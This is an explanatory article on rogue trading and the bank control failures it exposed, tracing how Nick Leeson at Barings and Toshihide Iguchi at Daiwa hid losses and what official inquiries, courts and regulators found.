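# Rogue Trading Scandals and the Bank Control Failures They Exposed

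## How banks check their traders

Rogue trading, or unauthorized trading, is trading for an employer's account, usually a bank's, that goes outside the trader's limits or mandate and that the trader hides from the employer. The bank bears any loss, and because the trades are hidden, it may learn of the loss only once it has become very large. Regulators treat rogue trading as a form of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

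Four cases are especially well documented. Nick Leeson's losses in Singapore brought down Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, in February 1995. Later that year Daiwa Bank of Osaka disclosed that Toshihide Iguchi had lost about $1.1 billion at its New York branch. Jérôme Kerviel's trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, and Kweku Adoboli's cost the Swiss bank UBS $2.3 billion in London in 2011. None of the four traded very complicated products. Knowing what an honest trade looks like and what records it leaves helps explain how they hid their positions.

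### A futures trade from order to settlement

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. With futures on a share index there is nothing to deliver, so the two sides settle the difference in cash. The buyer gains when the index rises and the seller gains when it falls.

Suppose a trader in a bank's front office, which consists of the traders and their managers, wants to buy index futures. The order goes to an exchange, often through a broker, and the exchange matches it with someone else's order to sell. The exchange's clearing house then stands between the two sides, so neither has to rely on the other to pay.

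Next the trader or an assistant records the trade in the bank's front-office system, entering the contract, quantity, price and counterparty (the other side of the trade). The assistant often belongs to the middle office, the staff who record trades and check risk and daily profit. The bank uses this entry in its risk report and its first estimate of the day's profit, before it has any outside record to check the entry against.

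The back office then confirms, settles and accounts for the trade. Futures trades are easy to confirm because the clearing broker sends the bank a daily statement of its holdings. Over-the-counter trades, which two banks agree privately, come with no such statement, so each back office has to ask the other side whether it recognizes the terms. The US Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (2002), written for bank examiners, calls for oral trades to be confirmed as soon as possible. But according to *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inspection report on Kerviel, market custom was to confirm trades with a deferred start date only a few days before that date. The bank did not confirm trades between its own group companies, and compared the two sides' records once a month.

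The exchange also requires margin, which is security against losses. The bank first puts up a deposit, called initial margin, in cash or bonds. Each day after that, the clearing house revalues every contract at the closing price, collects cash from the losing side and pays it to the winning side. A bank with a losing futures position therefore has to pay out cash as the losses occur, whatever its internal reports show.

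Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same trades or cash, and a mismatch is called a break. The *Final Notice* (2012) on UBS from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, uses "break" for mismatches between two of a bank's systems and between the bank and a counterparty. Many breaks have ordinary causes, such as a typing error or a late entry, and the natural first step is to ask the trader what happened, which is a weakness if the trader is hiding something.

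Somebody outside the front office has to value the position and check the profit. At UBS, product control, a team in the finance division, did this. The trade ends when the trader sells the same contracts or they expire, and the clearing house returns the deposit.

### Positions, limits and lines of defense

A purchase of index futures with nothing to offset it is a directional position, which gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. If the bank has sold clients a product that will cost it money when the index rises, it can buy futures as a hedge to cancel that risk.

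Arbitrage means trying to profit from a difference between two prices for the same or nearly the same thing. Leeson was allowed to buy Japanese futures on either the Singapore or the Osaka exchange and sell equivalent ones on the other when their prices drifted apart. Whichever way the market moved, the gain on one exchange would roughly cancel the loss on the other, leaving the small price difference as profit. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) argued that this authorized business helped Leeson hide his unauthorized trades. His managers expected very large positions and large margin payments, so neither alarmed them.

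Arbitrage and hedging also explain why banks measure positions in two ways. If a trader has bought €300 million of futures and sold €290 million of the same contract, the gross position is €590 million and the net position is €10 million. Risk limits, the ceilings a bank sets on what a desk may hold, often apply to the net figure. UBS allowed Adoboli's desk $50 million net overnight and $100 million net during the day, and Kerviel's desk had a net limit of €125 million. A net limit is a sensible way to cap market losses as long as both sides are real. A fictitious trade, which is an entry in the bank's systems for a trade that no outside party has agreed to, defeats the limit by reducing the net position, but it does not reduce the gross position. An updated Société Générale handbook of January 2008 required a daily check of both net and gross positions, but the bank had not yet circulated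 it when Kerviel's trades came to light.

Trading desks also make honest mistakes, such as buying when the client wanted to sell. An error account holds the resulting trades until someone corrects them, and its balance should be small and short-lived. According to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, Leeson opened account 88888 in July 1992 for mistakes by inexperienced staff. He then used it for his unauthorized trades.

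Custody is a different business, in which a bank holds securities, such as government bonds, that still belong to its customers. Someone who runs custody and also trades can sell customers' bonds to cover losses in the trading account. Iguchi confessed to doing this, according to the charges the Federal Reserve (1995) brought against Daiwa.

Separation of duties should make it much harder to hide a position, because nobody can both carry out a transaction and record or approve it. Leeson, however, ran the back office that processed his own trades. Some banks also require block leave, an unbroken absence, often of two weeks, during which other people do the employee's work. They do so because a hidden position needs regular upkeep, and a substitute may notice when the upkeep stops. Time's *A Blown Billion* reported that Iguchi took few vacations, each lasting only several days.

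Banks commonly arrange their checks in three lines of defense. The FSA described how this worked at UBS. The first line was the business itself, including front-office supervisors and an operations division that verified and settled trades. The second was the risk, finance and compliance divisions, including product control. The third was internal audit, which examined the bank's controls independently and reported to the chairman of the board and the risk committee. This system depends on people in unglamorous jobs being able to stand up to traders, so the Federal Reserve manual calls for highly qualified staff in back-office control functions as well as on the trading desk.

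### An invented example

If an index stands at 8,000 points and each futures contract pays €25 a point, one contract is worth €200,000. (This is realistic, since Société Générale's inspectors valued 6,000 contracts on the DAX, the German share index, at nearly €1.2 billion.) A trader with a net limit of €20 million buys 500 contracts, worth €100 million. To hide the breach, the trader enters a fictitious sale of 500 contracts at the same price in the front-office system. The exchange takes a deposit of 8%. The next day the index falls 2%, to 7,840.

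| Record | Where its figures come from | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Entries in the front-office system | Net position zero | Net position zero |
| Profit report | The same entries, at closing prices | Zero | €2 million lost, €2 million "gained": zero |
| Exchange statement | The exchange's own record | 500 contracts bought, worth €100 million | 500 contracts bought, worth €98 million |
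| Margin account | Payments to the clearing house | €8 million deposited | €8 million deposited and €2 million paid out |

A manager can expose the position by comparing the bank's own list of futures with the exchange statement, but not by comparing the risk report with the profit report, because both reports are based on the same false entry. The front-office system shows 500 contracts bought, 500 sold and none outstanding, while the exchange statement shows 500 outstanding. This discrepancy exists on the first day, before the market has moved. Société Générale's inspectors ran essentially this comparison after the event and found 24 fictitious futures trades for 18 January 2008.

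Cash payments offer another way to detect the false sale. The bank has paid out €2 million in margin on a day when the desk reported no loss. To notice this, someone must see the margin for this one trader and ask whether the amount makes sense. Société Générale's back office paid each clearing house one combined sum a day and checked only that the clearing broker's demand matched the bank's accounts. That check passes if the false sale is in the front-office system but never reaches the accounts, because the 500 contracts are real and the bank does owe the €2 million.

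A more careful trader would enter the false sale as a forward instead of a future. A forward is a private contract with another bank that works much like a future, and this one might start in a month. The bank's records then match the exchange's at 500 futures, and the net position is still zero. Only the other bank can reveal that the sale is false, and the back office may not ask it to confirm the sale until a few days before the start date. Before then, the trader can cancel the forward and enter a new one. Kerviel used deferred start dates in this way, among other methods.

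The trader can also increase both the real and the fake trades without changing the internal reports. With €1 billion in real purchases and €1 billion in fake sales, the risk report still shows zero, but the deposit is €80 million and a 2% fall costs €20 million in cash. Margin gets harder to overlook as the position grows, but by then the loss has grown too. Comparing positions catches the problem much earlier.

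### Bad trades, theft and rogue trading

A trader who buys futures within the limit, records them honestly and loses money has made a bad trade or had bad luck. The bank could see the position and chose to carry it. The definition of rogue trading does not depend on the size of the loss, or require a loss at all. At the end of 2007, for example, Kerviel was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion.

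Rogue trading differs from theft in that the gains and losses go to the bank's account, and the trader benefits indirectly, most obviously through a bonus. Société Générale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled funds, but they did find that part of his declared earnings, which would have counted toward his bonus, came from concealed positions. Iguchi's case involved both rogue trading and theft. He sold securities belonging to the bank and its customers to cover his trading losses, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and embezzlement (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

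Concealment is harder to judge. Kerviel's manager tolerated directional positions that Kerviel opened and closed within a single day, although they had nothing to do with his assignment. Because the manager knew of them, they do not fit the definition well. The overnight positions that Kerviel covered with fictitious trades fit it if his superiors were unaware of them, as the bank's inspectors concluded. The classification therefore depends partly on what managers knew, which a bank and its former trader have reason to dispute.

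### The four cases and the evidence for them

The Barings loss in the table rises to £927 million when it includes the cost of closing the positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. The €4.9 billion for Société Générale is the €6.4 billion it lost when it sold Kerviel's last position, minus his hidden profit from 2007.

The rogue trading at Barings was discovered in stages. The Independent reported that in January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in margin payments on account 88888. A Barings manager, worried by the unreconciled position in Singapore, planned a visit for 6 February. The FSA gave the date of discovery at UBS but did not describe how it happened.

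| Bank and trader | Years | Product | Loss | Trader's post | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, Nick Leeson | 1992–1995 | Futures on Japanese shares and government bonds, and share index options (rights to buy or sell at a set price) | £827 million | General manager and head trader in Singapore, also in charge of the back office | Queries about margin and an unreconciled position, January and February 1995 |
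| Daiwa Bank, Toshihide Iguchi | 1984–1995 | US Treasury securities | About $1.1 billion | Head of Treasury trading and of custody at the New York branch | His written confession to the bank's president, 1995 |
| Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel | 2005–2008 | Mainly share index futures | €4.9 billion | Trader on a listed-products desk in Paris | A capital calculation flagged eight fictitious forwards, and a call to the supposed counterparty exposed them, January 2008 |
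| UBS, Kweku Adoboli | 2008–2011 | Mainly share index futures | $2.3 billion | Trader on the exchange-traded funds desk in London | Breaks in July and August 2011; UBS became aware of the trading on 14 September |

The evidence comes from people with different interests and unequal access to information. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision wrote the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), but Leeson declined to cooperate and legal obstacles kept some Singapore documents from the board, as the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The Federal Reserve's account of Daiwa consists of allegations based largely on Iguchi's confession. Société Générale investigated itself. The FSA relied on an independent investigation that UBS commissioned at the regulators' request, and UBS then settled. Other evidence comes from the traders' trials, the traders' own accounts,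 and researchers' loss databases, models and experiments.

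## Barings, 1992–1995: what the official inquiries found

Britain and Singapore each held an official inquiry into the collapse of Barings. The Board of Banking Supervision published its report in London on 18 July 1995. Singapore's finance minister had appointed Michael Lim and Nicky Tan of the accountants Price Waterhouse as inspectors in March. Their report came out on 17 October, according to the National Library Board. The two inquiries give much the same account of Leeson's trading but disagree about the bank's senior managers. The British inquiry found them incompetent, while the Singapore inspectors accused them of a cover-up.

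### The authorized trades and the real ones

Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary that traded on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX). Barings allowed him to carry out customers' orders and to arbitrage between Singapore and Osaka, but never to sell options. In the arbitrage, which Barings called switching, he was to buy contracts on one exchange, sell contracts on the other, and reverse both trades once the price gap had closed. An Osaka contract on the Nikkei 225, the main Japanese share index, was twice the size of a Singapore one, so 1,000 contracts bought in Osaka had to be matched by 2,000 sold in Singapore.

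Leeson's real positions were not matched by offsetting ones. The figures below, for the end of February 1995, are in Singapore-size contracts. They come from *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that reproduces tables from the British report.

| Product | What Leeson reported | What account 88888 held |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 futures | 30,112 bought ($2.8 billion), supposedly matched by sales on another exchange | 61,039 bought ($7.0 billion) |
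| Japanese government bond futures | 15,940 sold ($9.0 billion), supposedly matched by purchases on another exchange | 28,034 sold ($19.7 billion) |
| Nikkei 225 options | None | 37,925 calls and 32,967 puts sold ($6.7 billion) |

The bond position equaled 85% of all outstanding March contracts, and the Nikkei position equaled about half of them.

The Nikkei futures were a bet on rising Japanese shares, and the bond futures were a bet on rising interest rates, which push bond prices down. The third position was in options. A call is an option to buy at a set price, called the strike, and a put is an option to sell at the strike. Leeson sold calls and puts in pairs with the same strike and expiry date, known as straddles, and collected a payment, the premium, for each option. If the index finished at the strike, he kept the full premium, but if it moved far in either direction, he lost much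 more than he had collected. Most of his strikes lay between 18,500 and 20,000 points, so he needed the Nikkei to stay roughly where it was. A bad shock to the Japanese economy could hurt all three positions at once.

### How account 88888 worked

SIMEX listed account 88888 as a customer account belonging to Barings in London, while the Singapore subsidiary's system listed it as an error account. London's daily trading reports left it out because in July 1992 Leeson had asked a systems consultant, Edmund Wong, to remove it, but the margin file sent to London still included it. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, Baring Securities, the group's securities company, received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day for three years.

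Leeson also had to show profits from switching, so he used cross trades. In a cross trade, one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller, matching orders from two of its accounts. SIMEX allowed this at the market price if the member first called out the prices three times on the trading floor and nobody else took them. Leeson crossed trades between account 88888 and account 92000, which held the official Nikkei arbitrage for Barings' Japanese securities company. He then told the settlement staff to split each trade into several smaller ones and change the prices in the records.

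On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei futures from account 92000, the official account, at 17,810 points. The settlement records gave an average price of 18,815. At ¥500 a point for each contract, the 1,005-point difference added about ¥1.5 billion to the official account's profit and took the same amount from account 88888. Another altered trade that day moved ¥1.4 billion the other way. Over five cross trades between 20 and 26 January, the official account gained about ¥2.2 billion, or more than $20 million. Barings as a whole gained nothing, since it owned both accounts. Splitting the cross trades into smaller ones in the records made it look as if Leeson had been doing arbitrage at different times of the day. He also recorded trades between the accounts that had never taken place on the floor.

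Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, using confidential documents from the failed bank's administrators, that traders in the Singapore office knew much of the profitable arbitrage was fictitious. The brokers who executed the large transfers told the Singapore inspectors that they had merely followed Leeson's instructions.

Account 88888 kept losing money, so Leeson had to make it look empty whenever somebody might check the balance. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a High Court judgment on the bank's auditors, lists his methods. At the end of September 1992 he arranged a payment from London and recorded it as received on 30 September, although it arrived on 1 October. He did much the same that December. From February 1993 he canceled the balance at most month-ends with false entries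 and reversed them the next day. At some month-ends and year-ends, including December 1993, he sold options and credited the premiums to the account. He sold 34,400 options in November and December 1994, perhaps partly because he needed the premiums before the year-end, but he still had to use a false option trade to clear the account that December.

*How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995) reports that customer statements came in two copies, and that Leeson had staff shred the office copy for account 88888 and give him the other. In the data that SIMEX used to calculate margin, he offset the account's positions against those of the Japanese arbitrage account, which reduced the deposit the exchange required. Gleeson was working from a report for the administrators that relied largely on conversations with three London managers, who knew the systems well but also had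 their own conduct to explain.

### The money from London

Leeson could not pay margin with false entries, so he needed cash. At first he found it in Singapore, where SIMEX required his office to collect considerably more margin from customers than it had to deposit at the exchange, and he used the surplus. By early 1994 the surplus was no longer enough, and he began asking London for dollars that he did not link to any particular customer.

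Leeson or one of his staff made the requests at the end of each trading day, in round amounts. London's settlement staff could calculate from their own records how much margin customers owed. When Leeson asked for more than that, they assumed the rest was for positions of Barings' Japanese securities company. But that company got its funding from outside banks and other parts of the group. According to Gleeson, the unreconciled amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

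From November 1994 the requests for margin usually came as one round sum, split equally between customers' positions and the bank's own. The British inquiry thought it impossible for the two to need the same margin day after day. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, noticed the pattern and told the inquiry that it was "too much of a coincidence", but he blamed bad bookkeeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures and options settlements, recalled joking that London should send somebody's mother out to run the department. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a senior settlements clerk, discovered that a clerk in Singapore knew the total required and made up the individual figures to fit it.

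Barings had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994, and it sent another $835 million in the next two months. London could have checked these sums with SPAN, the program SIMEX used to calculate margin, and would have seen that Leeson was asking for far more than his reported positions required.

Managers generally believed that the bank was lending the money to customers, which should also have worried them. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that Barings had apparently lent customers more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral (Hansard, 1995). The credit committee never formally reviewed these loans, and no one asked who the borrowers were, although the Singapore office had only one outside customer of its own, the Tokyo branch of Banque Nationale de Paris.

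### How the loss grew

Leeson lost money almost from the beginning while reporting steady profits. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's figures:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

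Including the cost of closing the positions, Barings lost £927 million. Its recorded capital was about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* put it at £560 million, but the loss was far larger than either figure. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson's proposed bonus was $720,000. Recognizing his loss for that year would have turned the profit into a loss of about £83 million, unless Barings had cut the bonuses.

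Three-quarters of the loss came in the last two months. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, with the Nikkei at 19,350. Account 88888 then had no net position in Nikkei futures, but Leeson had sold tens of thousands of options through it. Three days later he bought 10,814 March futures. The following Monday the index fell about 1,000 points, so he was losing on the new futures as well as on the puts he had sold. He kept buying, and the account held 27,158 March contracts on 27 January and 55,206 on 22 February.

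*Not Just One Man* offers two possible reasons for the first purchase. Leeson may have thought the market had overreacted, or he may have hoped to push the index up and protect his options. He was not hedging, because a seller of puts loses when the index falls and would need to sell futures to offset that risk. Adding to a losing position is an old gambler's strategy, and it seemed to work briefly. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that at one point in early February he had recovered all his losses since the start of the year. He then lost money on the Nikkei futures, the bond futures and the options, most of it in two weeks.

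It is unclear how late Barings could still have saved itself. The Singapore inspectors thought it could probably have avoided collapse until February 1995, since losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the eventual total. *Not Just One Man* argues that by then a Nikkei position of about 30,000 contracts had already made collapse inevitable. A quarter of the eventual £827 million loss is about £207 million, which Barings' capital could have covered. But selling that many contracts in a falling market would have added to the losses, and Barings would still have held the options. The inspectors' view seems more plausible for early January, before Leeson bought the futures, than for the end of the month.

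### The warnings

According to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, which drew on the Singapore report, Leeson applied in early 1992 to register as a dealer with Britain's Securities and Futures Authority. The regulator found that he had falsely denied having unpaid court debts, an early warning about him. Barings sent him to Singapore that March.

Barings' internal auditors gave the clearest warning about Leeson's job in August 1994, when they reviewed the Singapore office. They called his control of both trading and settlement "an excessive concentration of powers" and saw a significant risk that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and approving the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank. Simon Jones, a director of the Singapore subsidiary, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but Leeson kept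 all four. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but management said there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. No senior manager in London checked whether anything had changed. Years later, in a court case reported in The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*, Jones said that the bank's chief executive had ordered him to concentrate on problems at another office.

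The High Court took a milder view of Leeson's two roles than Barings' internal auditors did. In its judgment on Deloitte & Touche, the Singapore subsidiary's outside auditor for 1992 and 1993, the court found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person in charge of both the front and back offices, and that this increased the risk only minimally. That may be a fair standard for an outside auditor in 1993, but it does less to excuse Barings' managers, who by August 1994 had a specific warning and a business reporting very large profits. The court also found Leeson's superiors at fault for failing to supervise his running of settlements.

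Deloitte missed two clues. It accepted the false date for the October 1992 payment without investigating further, and it overlooked an oddity in the 1993 balance sheet. Because the subsidiary collected more margin from customers than it deposited with SIMEX, it should have held more for customers than SIMEX held for it. The balance sheet showed the reverse, so some of the positions at SIMEX belonged to no customer. But the court ruled that after April 1994 the auditor's negligence no longer caused the losses, because by then Barings in London was itself funding the fraud. BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings* quotes the judge as saying that Barings kept funding Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find out why he needed the money.

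The British inquiry also concluded that Leeson's profits should have prompted close examination long before the collapse. Arbitrage usually earns little, since other banks can do the same trades. Yet at one point Barings' managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage brought in more than 60% of the revenue from the group's derivatives business worldwide. Senior managers believed that most of it came from Nikkei futures, but the reports attributed $7.4 million to those and $37.5 million to bond futures. Ron Baker, who headed the financial products group, and Mary Walz, who ran equity products under him, attributed the profits to the Singapore office's good communications and large flow of customer orders. Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, recalled someone asking "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?", but he was thinking about how to protect the business.

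London reacted slowly to the funding requests. Hawes was due to see Leeson in Singapore in October 1994, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. Baker and Walz called meetings late that year because they were not getting detailed answers. A report by another executive, Jeremy Stunt, satisfied them about funding costs, but Hawes still wanted someone to reconcile the loans to customers. Barings gave the job to Jones and Leeson, so Leeson was supposed to investigate his own requests. Another executive declined to move to Singapore to supervise the back office, and Hawes did not visit until February 1995.

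On 11 January 1995, SIMEX's head of audit and compliance, Yu Chuan Soo, wrote to the Singapore subsidiary to complain about a margin shortfall of about $116 million in the secret account 88888. He noted that the account needed more than $342 million in initial margin and that Barings appeared to have broken exchange rules by paying a customer's margin. According to The Independent, he also found it unacceptable that nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy to the heads of operations in London.

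About two weeks later Coopers & Lybrand, which was auditing the 1994 accounts, asked about a large sum apparently due from Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American investment firm. *Not Just One Man* puts it at $83 million, and The Independent at $75 million. Leeson had used this entry to clear account 88888 at the year-end. He gave the auditors a falsified confirmation and then false evidence that the money had arrived. Managers heard two explanations, one that Leeson had arranged an options deal between two outside firms without authority, and the other that Barings had paid $75 million to the wrong party. Either would have justified a serious investigation. On 13 February Ian Hopkins, the head of group risk control, told the management committee that the matter was an "operational error".

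Outsiders could see part of the position because the Osaka exchange published weekly figures. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked Barings about it. The committee that monitored Barings' market risk was uneasy about the position's size but believed that matching trades in Singapore canceled the risk. It told Leeson to reduce his positions, but the Singapore inspectors found that it did nothing to make sure he complied.

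The warnings also went to people who did not think Leeson was their responsibility. Barings had him report to local managers on administration and to product managers elsewhere on trading. James Bax, the regional manager in Singapore, thought Leeson answered to Baker or Walz on trading and to London on settlements. Jones saw his role as administrative. Walz believed that Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised the daily trading, while Gueler said Baker had told him in October 1994 that Leeson would report to London. Clarke told the Commons that nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson for any part of 1994.

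### Incompetence or concealment

The British inquiry blamed the late discovery on failed controls and confused management. It found that several people at Barings had not done their jobs properly. It could not establish Leeson's motives or rule out accomplices, partly because it had limited access to evidence in Singapore. The Independent reported that the Singapore inspectors had key evidence that the Bank of England did not.

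The inspectors also found a great deal of incompetence, but they went further with Peter Norris, Barings' chief executive, and Bax, accusing them of concealing the importance of the Spear, Leeds discrepancy and discouraging an independent investigation. They wrote that Norris kept the matter from other directors and tried to keep it out of the auditors' letters to management. Norris denied having had a long meeting with Leeson in Singapore that February, though several witnesses confirmed it. Both men denied any cover-up, but the inspectors did not believe them.

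The accusation concerned the bank's last weeks and did not depend on Norris or Bax having known about account 88888. The inspectors argued that managers could have found the account with any real investigation and had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". They noted that Barings found it within hours of Leeson's disappearance, which shows that it was easy to find once people looked, but not that anyone had known of it earlier. The evidence about Norris's motive was also weak. The inspectors conjectured that he did not want a larger failure to emerge after his predecessor had presided over losses of £11 million. The accounts of witnesses to the meeting are stronger evidence that he was hiding something, but they do not show what he knew.

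Later British court rulings on other managers fit the charge of incompetence. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a judge found that Tuckey, Baker and Anthony Gamby, the head of settlements, had been seriously incompetent in failing to understand and keep track of the switching business. He disqualified all three as company directors, Tuckey for four years, Baker for six and Gamby for five. The case did not decide whether Norris and Bax had hidden anything.

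Each inquiry was gentler toward its own country's central bank. The Governor of the Bank of England, which supervised Barings, chaired the British inquiry, and *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'* accused the inquiry of shifting the blame onto Leeson and one senior manager at the Bank. To limit the conflict of interest, Clarke had asked the board's independent members to review the Bank's role separately. They faulted the Bank for informally excusing Barings in 1993 from giving advance notice of exposures above 25% of its capital, and for taking almost two years to restore the limit. The board could not tell whether the delay had contributed to the collapse. The Singapore inspectors criticized the Bank more harshly and called SIMEX negligent for accepting Barings' assurances, but they did not mention the role of Singapore's central bank.

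The British inquiry drew five lessons for management, which the Reserve Bank of Australia summarized:

1. Managers have a duty to understand fully the businesses they manage.
2. Responsibility for each business must be clear, and everyone concerned must know who holds it.
3. Separation of duties is fundamental to any effective system of control.
4. Every business needs suitable controls, including independent risk management.
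5. Top management and the audit committee must make sure that significant weaknesses are fixed quickly once someone has identified them.

Critics found the inquiry's recommendations obvious. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), the Viscount of Falkland compared some of them to a car manual telling the driver to put the key in the ignition. But Barings' own auditors had already given the same advice as the third lesson in August 1994. Managers accepted most of that advice but did not carry it out, which makes the fifth lesson the most useful of the five. The Reserve Bank of Australia added that Barings was reorganizing at the time, partly to improve its controls, and that such projects leave a bank exposed until the new systems work. Leeson was still in charge of the back office when he fled Singapore on 23 February 1995, six months after the audit.

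## Daiwa Bank New York, 1984–1995: what the regulators' charges show

On 18 September 1995, less than seven months after Leeson fled Singapore, Daiwa Bank told American regulators that its New York branch had lost about $1.1 billion on US Treasury securities. The bank's controls had not caught Toshihide Iguchi, the trader responsible. He had confessed in a letter to the bank's president in July, and the bank had then hidden the loss until September.

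On 2 October the Federal Reserve (1995) and the New York State Banking Department ordered the branch to cut its trading and pay for outside accountants to examine its records. The Federal Reserve also issued a notice of charges, which is the main official account of what Iguchi did. The charges rested largely on his confession. The Federal Reserve needed only "reasonable cause to believe" them to issue the notice, and it planned to test them at a hearing in December. Iguchi, the bank and a former branch manager later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, so several of the October allegations now have better support.

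### Iguchi's two jobs

Iguchi joined the branch as a clerk in 1976, volunteered to trade in 1984 and took charge of its Treasury bond operations in 1986, according to *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. By his own account, he also ran the custody department, which held the bank's and its customers' securities, and could influence the back office. This let him falsify the branch's records to hide his trading losses and the sales of securities he made to cover them. Time reported that prosecutors counted 30,000 unauthorized transactions over 11 years, or about eleven every working day.

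Iguchi's custody job let him raise cash by selling securities he already controlled, whereas Leeson had to keep asking London for it.

Iguchi still had to hide that the securities were gone. The branch had deposited its Treasury securities with Bankers Trust, another New York bank, whose statements would have shown the shortage. Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case* (1999) lists the criminal charges that American prosecutors later brought against Daiwa. They include the forging of eleven Bankers Trust statements before the confession, the first for November 1986 and the last for June 1995. Two other charges concern false custody statements that Iguchi and the bank faxed to Daiwa's trust divisions to hide the misuse of $377 million of customers' securities.

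### How selling a customer's bond hides a loss

Suppose a customer leaves a $10 million Treasury bond with a bank for safekeeping. The bond matures in five years and pays 8% annual interest in two installments of $400,000. A trader who also manages the bank's custody of customers' securities loses $10 million, sells the customer's bond for $10 million and uses the money to settle the losing trades. The trading account now shows no loss. The customer's statement still lists the bond, so the customer has no reason to ask about it.

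On the next interest date, the US Treasury pays the interest to whoever bought the bonds, so the trader has to find $400,000 for the customer and sells some of another customer's bonds to get it. Those bonds pay interest too, so the next payment he has to cover is larger. If every bond pays 8% and sells at face value, the amount missing after *n* interest dates is $10 million × 1.04ⁿ.

| Time | What the bank owes customers on the missing bonds | Bonds the trader sells | Total missing |
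|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | $10 million, to cover the trading loss | $10.0 million |
| 6 months | $400,000 in interest | $400,000 | $10.4 million |
| 1 year | $416,000 in interest | $416,000 | $10.8 million |
| 5 years | $569,000 in interest, and $10 million when the first bond falls due | $10.6 million | $14.8 million |

After five years the first customer has received every payment on time, and other customers are missing $14.8 million of bonds. The shortage has grown by almost half without another losing trade. The trader can keep going as long as there are enough securities left to sell and nobody compares the bank's list with the outside custodian's. (A customer who wants to sell a bond early, or move it to another bank, only forces the trader to replace it sooner.)

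### Why inspections found nothing

Daiwa's shareholders later sued its directors in the Osaka District Court. According to Yamada's summary of the judgment, the branch had monthly inspections, occasional visits from internal auditors, a further regular inspection and an outside audit every three years. In all of them, the inspectors relied on Bankers Trust statements that had come through the custody department instead of asking Bankers Trust for its own figures, so they were comparing Iguchi's records with statements he had forged. The court considered direct confirmation from Bankers Trust indispensable and found the branch's method grossly inadequate.

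The court was less critical of the separation of duties. By June 1984 the branch had written rules dividing the front office from the back office, and the judges thought Iguchi's exact methods were too unclear to conclude that this system was defective. But the Federal Reserve charged that Daiwa had not adequately separated the two. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the court was judging the arrangements directors had set up and the Federal Reserve was concerned with who controlled the work in practice. Barings had a similar gap between what managers had agreed to and what Leeson did.

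The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the state banking department criticized the branch's internal controls in November 1992 and November 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995), examiners told the bank that Iguchi should not be responsible for both trading and the accounting for it. The branch's senior managers then told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated custody from trading. The regulators alleged that this was false and that Iguchi still controlled custody and some of the Treasury trading.

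To make the assurance believable, the branch promised to move the official in charge of Treasury trading permanently from its downtown office to its midtown one. But Iguchi, who was still head of custody, continued to supervise that official until September 1995. Prosecutors also accused the branch of lying for years about trading downtown at all. The Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Indicted, Ordered to Shut U.S. Operations* (1995) describes their allegation that the bank moved the traders to another office and disguised the trading room as a storage room when examiners visited between 1988 and 1993.

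By 1993 the Federal Reserve knew that the branch had deceived it about some matters. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told the Senate Banking Committee that staff prepared an enforcement action that year, but the Federal Reserve dropped it when Daiwa promised to address the concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’* reports that he admitted regulators had missed clues. American Banker's *Greenspan Tells Panel Fed Dropped the Ball in Scrutinizing Daiwa* quotes him as conceding that "a more robust follow-up" might have uncovered the problem sooner. Examiners had treated Iguchi's two jobs as a weakness to correct and had not focused on the possibility that he was already misusing customers' funds. They could have learned whether the securities were still there by asking Bankers Trust directly, but not from a promise to divide the jobs, even a sincere one.

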